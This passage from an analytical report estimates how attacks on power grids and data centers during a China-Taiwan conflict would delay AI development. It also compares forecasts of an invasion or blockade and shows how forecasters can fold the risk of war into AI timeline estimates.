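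A single company can depend much more on one site. Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites, compared with its estimates of the computing power each company used at the end of 2025, suggest that the largest site accounts for roughly 47% of SpaceXAI's computing power, 39% of Anthropic's, at most 22% of OpenAI's and at most 13% of Google DeepMind's. The last two figures are upper limits because other users may share those sites.

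### If the largest site goes dark

About 470,000 of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used at the end of 2025, or 39%, were in New Carlisle. Suppose a company with the same share of its computing power at its largest site loses electricity there, and the war has already cut off Taiwan's chips, so the company can't add new ones. The table shows how much computing power it loses over a year and how far behind it still is once the site is running again. The estimate of how far behind it is uses the same learning curve and normal growth rates as the blockade estimates.

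| Site dark for | Share of the year's computing power lost | Extra delay that remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.75% | About a day |
| One month | 3.3% | About five days |
| One year | 39% | About a month |

The remaining delay is short because the chips come back online and the company has missed only some experiments. The release of a model in training at the site could still be delayed by the full length of the outage. Developers regularly save copies of unfinished models, so they would lose only a few hours of work when the power failed.

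The loss would be more serious if the chips burned. After a year without 39% of its accelerators or any deliveries from Taiwan, the company would be 12 months behind instead of about nine. It would have made no progress, because better algorithms would only just have made up for the missing chips. In peacetime, it could replace the lost chips in about four months at its normal rate of growth.

Anthropic's own dependence on New Carlisle has probably fallen since, because it has rented several other sites, including Colossus 1.

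### Hours for software, years for transformers

Companies have usually restored service quickly after cyberattacks. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and the power companies restored it within about six hours. A second attack a year later left part of Kyiv without power for about an hour. In 2021 a criminal attack shut the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, for about six days.

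Accidental outages also tend to be short when the equipment survives. A blackout in August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most of them had power again within two days. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud network disrupted much of the internet for about 15 hours, according to Halverson in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*. If a Chinese cyberattack caused outages this short, even the one-week row of the table would be pessimistic. A government that had prepared for years might cause longer outages, especially if it struck many utilities at once and their repair crews had to choose where to start.

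Broken transformers are a much bigger problem. Large ones change the voltage between power plants, long-distance lines and cities. They can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build many of them to order. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for a power transformer. The United States imports most of them, some from South Korea, so a wide war in Asia could make the wait longer.

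A damaged transformer doesn't always cause a blackout, though. An attack on a California substation in 2013 damaged 17 transformers, but the utility rerouted power, avoided a major outage and finished the repairs in less than a month. Utilities also keep some spares and have agreements to share them. The two-and-a-half-year wait would matter most if an attack destroyed more transformers than the spares could replace.

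### What Ukraine's grid has withstood

Ukraine provides the best evidence of what sustained bombing does to a modern grid. Russia began to attack Ukraine's grid systematically in October 2022. On November 23, a single wave of missiles cut off power to most of the country. Four days later, the grid could again meet about 80% of demand.

The International Energy Agency estimated that Russia damaged about half of Ukraine's large substations in 2022 and 2023. Yet by April 2023 Ukraine had enough electricity to resume exports. Allies had sent replacement equipment, engineers had rerouted power around the damage, and demand was much lower than before the war.

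Russia did more lasting harm in 2024, when it concentrated on power plants. That summer, Ukraine's generating capacity fell more than two gigawatts short of the peak demand of 12 gigawatts, and the government had to schedule blackouts. Attacks caused another energy emergency in January 2026, more than three years after the campaign began.

So the usual result was rationing, with some areas dark for days. If American data centers lost a sixth of their electricity for a year, about the same share as in Ukraine's summer shortage, this would add just over a month to the delay from a one-year chip cutoff. But a government could protect AI data centers from a shortage because of their military value, or cut them off first to keep homes and hospitals running. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator cut power to large new users in an emergency.

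Ukraine's experience is probably close to a worst case for the United States, because Russia can attack from next door with thousands of drones and missiles a month and China can't. But Ukraine also received help from countries whose factories were safe, and such help might be scarcer in a war that involved much of Asia.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran showed in 2026 that data centers can be early targets in a war. The day after the United States and Israel attacked it, Iran sent drones at American-owned data centers in the Gulf, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and their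 power supply, and water used to fight the fires did further damage (AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026)). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that banks and payment companies lost services.

AWS warned within days that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). More drone activity caused a second disruption in Bahrain later in March. In April, AWS lost a second group of data centers there, and the whole region was lost as a result.

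In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it couldn't restore access in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates (a zone is one or more data centers). It was still repairing the other two zones. It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Some customers permanently lost data that they had stored only in the zones AWS couldn't restore.

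These outages were far longer than any of the cyber outages above, but they may overstate how long an American AI company would need to recover. The fighting continued for months, and AWS had little reason to hurry once most of its customers had moved elsewhere. A company that had lost two-fifths of its computing power would try much harder to restore it. But AWS could still buy replacement chips, which would be nearly impossible during a war over Taiwan.

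The Gulf sites were also ordinary cloud data centers. The Wall Street Journal noted that AI data centers tend to be much larger and therefore easier to hit. Each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion to build and equip. After the strikes, Emirati officials considered spreading out a planned AI complex, putting parts of it underground and adding drone defenses.

### Backup power and spare sites

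During an outage, a data center's batteries take over at once, and its diesel generators can typically run for one to three days on fuel stored at the site. That would cover most of the cyber outages described above, if the company had bought enough generators for its AI chips as well as its ordinary servers. Once that fuel ran out, a site the size of New Carlisle would need around 200 tanker trucks of diesel a day, which would be hard to arrange during a regional blackout. Some AI companies have built gas turbines at their data centers, which could run for much longer as long as they still received gas.

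Spreading work across several sites helps if they are far enough apart. AWS places the zones in each region within 100 km of each other, a separation that usually protects against a fire or a local power failure. In the Emirates, drones disabled two of the three zones at the same time, so companies that relied on nearby backups lost service, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who moved their work to other continents restored service.

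AI companies have plenty of sites in different states, but much less spare capacity. An AWS customer could move to another region because AWS had servers free there. A frontier developer that lost its largest site would have to divert chips from its customers or research, or outbid other companies for more. It would still have its models, since a company can easily store copies in several places.

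A chip cutoff would make it easier to recover from an attack that knocked out a data center's power. Companies would have half-empty buildings with working power connections, because the accelerators meant for them would be stuck in Taiwan. They could move undamaged chips from the data center into those buildings. At the usual speed of installation this would take a few months, far less than the wait for a new transformer, so the chips would probably not sit idle for a whole year. Moving them wouldn't help if the whole region had lost power.

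Companies could also rebuild AI data centers. The largest have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but a new building would be of little use until Taiwan or another supplier could provide chips for it.

### Would China risk it?

China's main reason to attack American infrastructure would be to slow the movement of troops and supplies to the Pacific. It would have to attack early for this to work, but a blackout in the United States might make it impossible for a president who was still hesitating to stay out of the war. That could backfire on China, because American intervention decided most of the CSIS invasion games. American forces could also retaliate against Chinese power plants and data centers. Hackers can lose their access once they use it, because defenders then know what to look for.

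Jones doubts that fear of retaliation is enough. He argues that nuclear weapons no longer deter conventional attacks on a homeland, because Iran has fired missiles at Israel and Ukraine regularly strikes Russia, though both targets have nuclear weapons. His examples show only that nuclear weapons don't prevent every conventional attack. China would also have far more to lose than Ukraine, which was already fighting for its survival when it struck back. A closer comparison is May 2025, when India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fired missiles and drones at each other's territory but agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

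China would be more likely to attack the United States if American forces bombed the Chinese mainland, because it might then see such attacks as a proportionate reply. AI data centers could become targets in their own right if China believed that they were helping American forces to win, or that the United States would end the war with a decisive lead in AI.

Short cyber outages therefore seem much more likely than lasting physical damage, and most would delay AI progress by days. Widespread destruction could do more harm than the chip cutoff itself. If a leading company lost half its accelerators at the start of a one-year cutoff, its delay at the end of the year would be 13 months instead of nine, and its AI capabilities would be weaker than when the war began.

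These estimates come from a formula based on chip deliveries and research speed, so none of them applies to a nuclear war. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads and is adding more. The United States has several thousand. If either country used them against the other's cities, survivors would need food, medical care and a working government long before anyone trained another AI model.

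## How likely these conflicts are, and how forecasters treat them

Published forecasts of a Chinese attack on Taiwan range from about 2% to more than 10% a year. Most are about an invasion, a few are about a blockade, and hardly any are about a quarantine, although a quarantine is probably the most likely of the three.

### Governments, think tanks and surveys

Bloomberg Economics uses words, not numbers, to rate how likely its scenarios are in the five years from early 2026. It gives war a low probability "for now". It also gives a total blockade a low probability, because a blockade could escalate and wouldn't guarantee China control of the island. It doesn't rate a quarantine separately, and a quarantine could count as either a blockade or rising tensions. Bloomberg's analysts describe customs inspections as a mild form of blockade, but they also include attempts to control the sea and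 air around Taiwan in the rising tensions they consider most likely.

American intelligence agencies concluded in their annual threat assessment, published on March 18, 2026, that China's leaders don't currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). The agencies think Chinese officials see a landing as extremely difficult, with a serious risk of failure. Yang of CNN reports that the agencies expect Beijing to weigh the readiness of its forces, politics in Taiwan and the chance of American intervention.

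A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, the Taipei Times noted. The two statements are compatible because the Pentagon's is about China's ability and the other is about its intentions. The conclusion about 2027 also does not rule out a blockade that year or an invasion the year after. The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* mentions concerns that American intelligence has become too political, and suggests that events in the Middle East could make Xi more likely to strike late this decade or early in the next.

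Purges in China's army are a reason to expect a delay. In January 2026 the authorities detained Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, argues that his successors will need a few years to put new policies into practice, and that China seems, for now, to have lost the ability to take Taiwan by force. It adds that the Communist Party has gone to war unprepared before.

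Survey results are more worrying, partly because the questions cover milder events. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations reported that the experts it surveyed saw at least a 50% chance of a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026, according to Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*, though such a crisis could end without any ships being stopped. In *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, Von Sydow (2024) found a similar pattern in forecasts made between 2013 and 2023. Many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, yet forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low.

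### Why an invasion market doesn't count a blockade

Each probability on a forecasting platform applies to a narrowly defined event. For example, Polymarket, where people bet real money, has a market called *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* It pays out if China begins a military offensive to take control of any inhabited territory that Taiwan governs. That would include a landing on Kinmen, even if it didn't delay any shipments of accelerators from Taiwan, but not a blockade that closed every Taiwanese port, because a blockade isn't an attempt to seize land.

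Other markets explicitly exclude blockades. On the play-money betting site Manifold, the rules of *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027* list blockades among the events that don't count as an invasion.

Accrue's *Will China blockade Taiwan by June 30?* gives the rules for Polymarket's separate blockade markets. To count as a blockade, China must use force or threats to keep normal foreign trade out of the main island's ports or airports for at least 24 hours. Exercises, customs delays, voluntary detours by shipowners and the inspection of a single ship don't count. Much of a quarantine would therefore fall outside the blockade market as well. A one-day blockade would count, though it would barely affect AI companies.

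The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since ended, asked volunteer forecasters a broader question. *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2024) covered all three events within six months. A blockade or invasion counted even if it failed, but an attack had to hit something on the main island, and cyberattacks didn't count. This is closer to what an AI company would want to know, since any of these events could stop chip deliveries.

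### The numbers compared

The longest-range forecasts come from Metaculus, where people compete for accuracy instead of money. In March 2025, forecasters on its question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) put the chance at 25% by 2030 and 34% by 2035. That November, they put it at 10% by 2028. *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023), also on Metaculus, has the same format but only 90 forecasters, compared with almost 900 for the invasion question.

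For nearer dates, TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) gives Polymarket's price for "Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?" The table also includes Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, Polymarket's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's last forecast, from *Forecasted Questions*. The last column converts each forecast into a yearly risk, assuming the risk stays constant over the period.

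| Event | Platform | Date of forecast | Probability | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion by end of 2026 | Polymarket | May 2026 | 7% | 11% |
| Invasion by end of 2027 | Polymarket, in TradingPedia | June 2026 | 15.5% | 10% |
| Invasion by 2028 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold | May 2026 | 32% | 10% |
| Invasion by 2030 | Metaculus | March 2025 | 25% | 6% |
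| Blockade in 2026 | Polymarket | June 2026 | 7% | 12% |
| Blockade by 2030 | Metaculus | June 2025 | 40% | 11% |
| Blockade by 2035 | Metaculus | June 2025 | 70% | 12% |
| Invasion, blockade or attack within six months | RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | 1% | 2% |

The betting prices for an invasion are probably too high. In June 2026, a bet against an invasion by the end of 2027 cost 84.5 cents and paid a dollar after 18 months if none happened. For someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the bet was worth making only if the chance of an invasion was below about 10%. So a price of 15.5% for an invasion could reflect a belief of around 10%, which matches the Metaculus forecast. The market also counts landings on small islands as invasions, and its price changes a good deal. In April it was 20%, according to The Straits Times.

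Prediction markets may also be missing the people who know most. Neither China nor Taiwan permits bets on these markets, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026).

The blockade forecasts deserve less trust than the invasion forecasts. Traders had bet only $22,619 on Polymarket's blockade market for 2026, so one person could have moved the price, while the invasion market for the same year had attracted over $23 million. Metaculus's 40% chance of a blockade by 2030 is also hard to reconcile with the RAND forecasters' estimate of 2% a year, which would amount to about 9% over the same period. The RAND estimate covers invasions and attacks as well as blockades, so it should be the higher of the two.

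Adding up the rows would overstate the danger, because an invasion would almost certainly come with a blockade. Metaculus's figures for 2030 imply a 40% chance of an invasion or a blockade if every invasion includes a blockade, and a 65% chance if the two never coincide. A figure near 40% is much more plausible.

An invasion risk of 2% to 6% a year seems reasonable given this evidence. The lower end fits the RAND forecast and the intelligence assessment, and the upper end fits the Metaculus forecast. For a blockade, anything from 2% to 10% is defensible. A quarantine is presumably more likely than either, but a precise figure would be a guess.

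### War in AI forecasts

Most forecasts of AI progress extend past trends or ask when researchers will solve certain problems, and few include war as a separate step. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is an exception. It estimates the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and arrives at 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. One condition is that no war prevents transformative AI by that date, which the paper gives a 70% chance, assuming the earlier conditions on its list are met.

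Taiwan is their main example. They expect an invasion to drastically cut TSMC's output of AI chips for many years. They also warn that forecasters tend to treat a low probability of derailment as zero.

One critic replied that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel perhaps two, so losing TSMC shouldn't make transformative AI impossible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but expected a delay of several years. They said Nvidia would have to rework its designs, wait for new fabs and win capacity from Samsung's existing customers. They added that Nvidia might already be using all the capacity Samsung could offer by the 2030s.

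Their answer is convincing about the delay, since the other chipmakers couldn't quickly replace Taiwan's packaging either. The 30% is harder to defend. A delay of a few years prevents transformative AI by 2043 only if it would otherwise have arrived shortly before then, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest the odds of that might be 50–50. The chance of a sufficiently serious war by 2043 would then have to be about 60%, or 4.5% a year, to produce their 30%. That is within the range of the invasion forecasts, but those forecasts also include wars that end quickly or spare the fabs. Removing the war step would change their conclusion little, raising the result from 0.4% to just under 0.6%.

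*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, instead treats conflict over Taiwan as a possible result of the AI race. In it, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan because American companies have so much more computing power.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could begin before either government thinks much about advanced AI, and then delay it. China's leaders have reasons to act over Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI, including Xi's age and his wish for a legacy. According to the essay, a forecasting model can reasonably leave out such shocks, but forecasters should say so and ideally estimate how likely the shocks are. It notes that the published forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, don't mention a conflict. It also cites a scenario in which China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, after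 American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

The argument depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. The author first claimed that the *AI 2027* forecasters had come to expect a rapid takeoff in the 2030s, but narrowed the claim to some of them after Kokotajlo objected in the comments. The author concedes that people who are confident of superhuman AI before 2030 should give the argument less weight. This is a significant concession, given how fast AI advanced in 2026. But even if superhuman AI arrives in 2029, a war could start in the two or three years before then.

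Few AI forecasts include a war. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an informal online post, starts from the computing power that *AI 2027* gives its fictional American and Chinese companies. It assumes that an invasion cuts the flow of new chips to the American company by a factor of 12 to 18, and that the government then gives the company its rivals' computers, which multiplies its computing power by 2.5. Under these assumptions, if the invasion happened in March 2026, the Chinese company would match the American one's total computing power by mid-2028.

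This result is weak evidence, because in the code the Chinese company's computing power keeps growing fivefold a year despite the war, even though both countries would have to rely on domestic chips, according to the post's text. In another version in the post, where progress depends less on computing power, the American company can keep its lead unless China steals its model. Which company leads therefore depends on the same uncertain link between chips and research speed that dominates the estimates of delay.

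### Combining a probability with a delay

A forecaster who has left out war can account for it by multiplying its probability by the delay it would cause. For example, a 10% chance of a war that delays a given AI capability by two years moves the average arrival date back by 2.4 months. A two-year delay is somewhat longer than the one that two years without Taiwanese chips would cause.

That average describes nobody's actual future, since AI arrives on time in nine cases out of ten and two years late in the tenth. The effect on the median (the date by which the capability is as likely as not to have arrived) depends on how uncertain the forecast was to begin with. The table assumes a bell-shaped forecast:

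| Original forecast, 90% range | Shift in the average | Shift in the median | Shift in the date with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ± 10 months | 2.4 months | 0.8 months | 14 months |
| Median ± 20 months | 2.4 months | 1.6 months | 7 months |
| Median ± 6.6 years | 2.4 months | 2.3 months | 3 months |

Adding the risk of war to a narrow forecast hardly moves the median but greatly lengthens the late tail. Someone who was 95% sure of seeing the capability within ten months of the median would have to allow two years to stay that sure. Most real AI forecasts are wide. Adding the risk of war moves their median almost as much as their average, but it lengthens the late tail by only a few months because these forecasts already included very late dates.

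Rare, severe conflicts can matter more than common, mild ones. A 50% chance of a four-week quarantine that stopped all chip deliveries would delay the average date by just over a week, while a 5% chance of losing Taiwan's fabs for two years would delay it by about a month.

A forecast should count only the chance of a war before the AI capability would have arrived, because a later war can't delay it. For a capability expected at the start of 2028, Metaculus's 10% chance of an invasion, multiplied by a 19-month delay, would add about two months to the expected date. For one expected in 2035, the 34% chance would add more than six months, though factories outside Taiwan should make the delay shorter by then.

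Adding a delay for war makes sense only if the original forecast left war out. If a forecaster already chose a later date partly because of Taiwan, adding the delay counts the risk twice, so it helps to state what a forecast includes. The multiplication also assumes that war and AI progress are independent. If *AI 2027* is right that an American lead could provoke China, war would be more likely in the futures where AI advances fastest, and the earliest arrival dates would be the most likely to be delayed.
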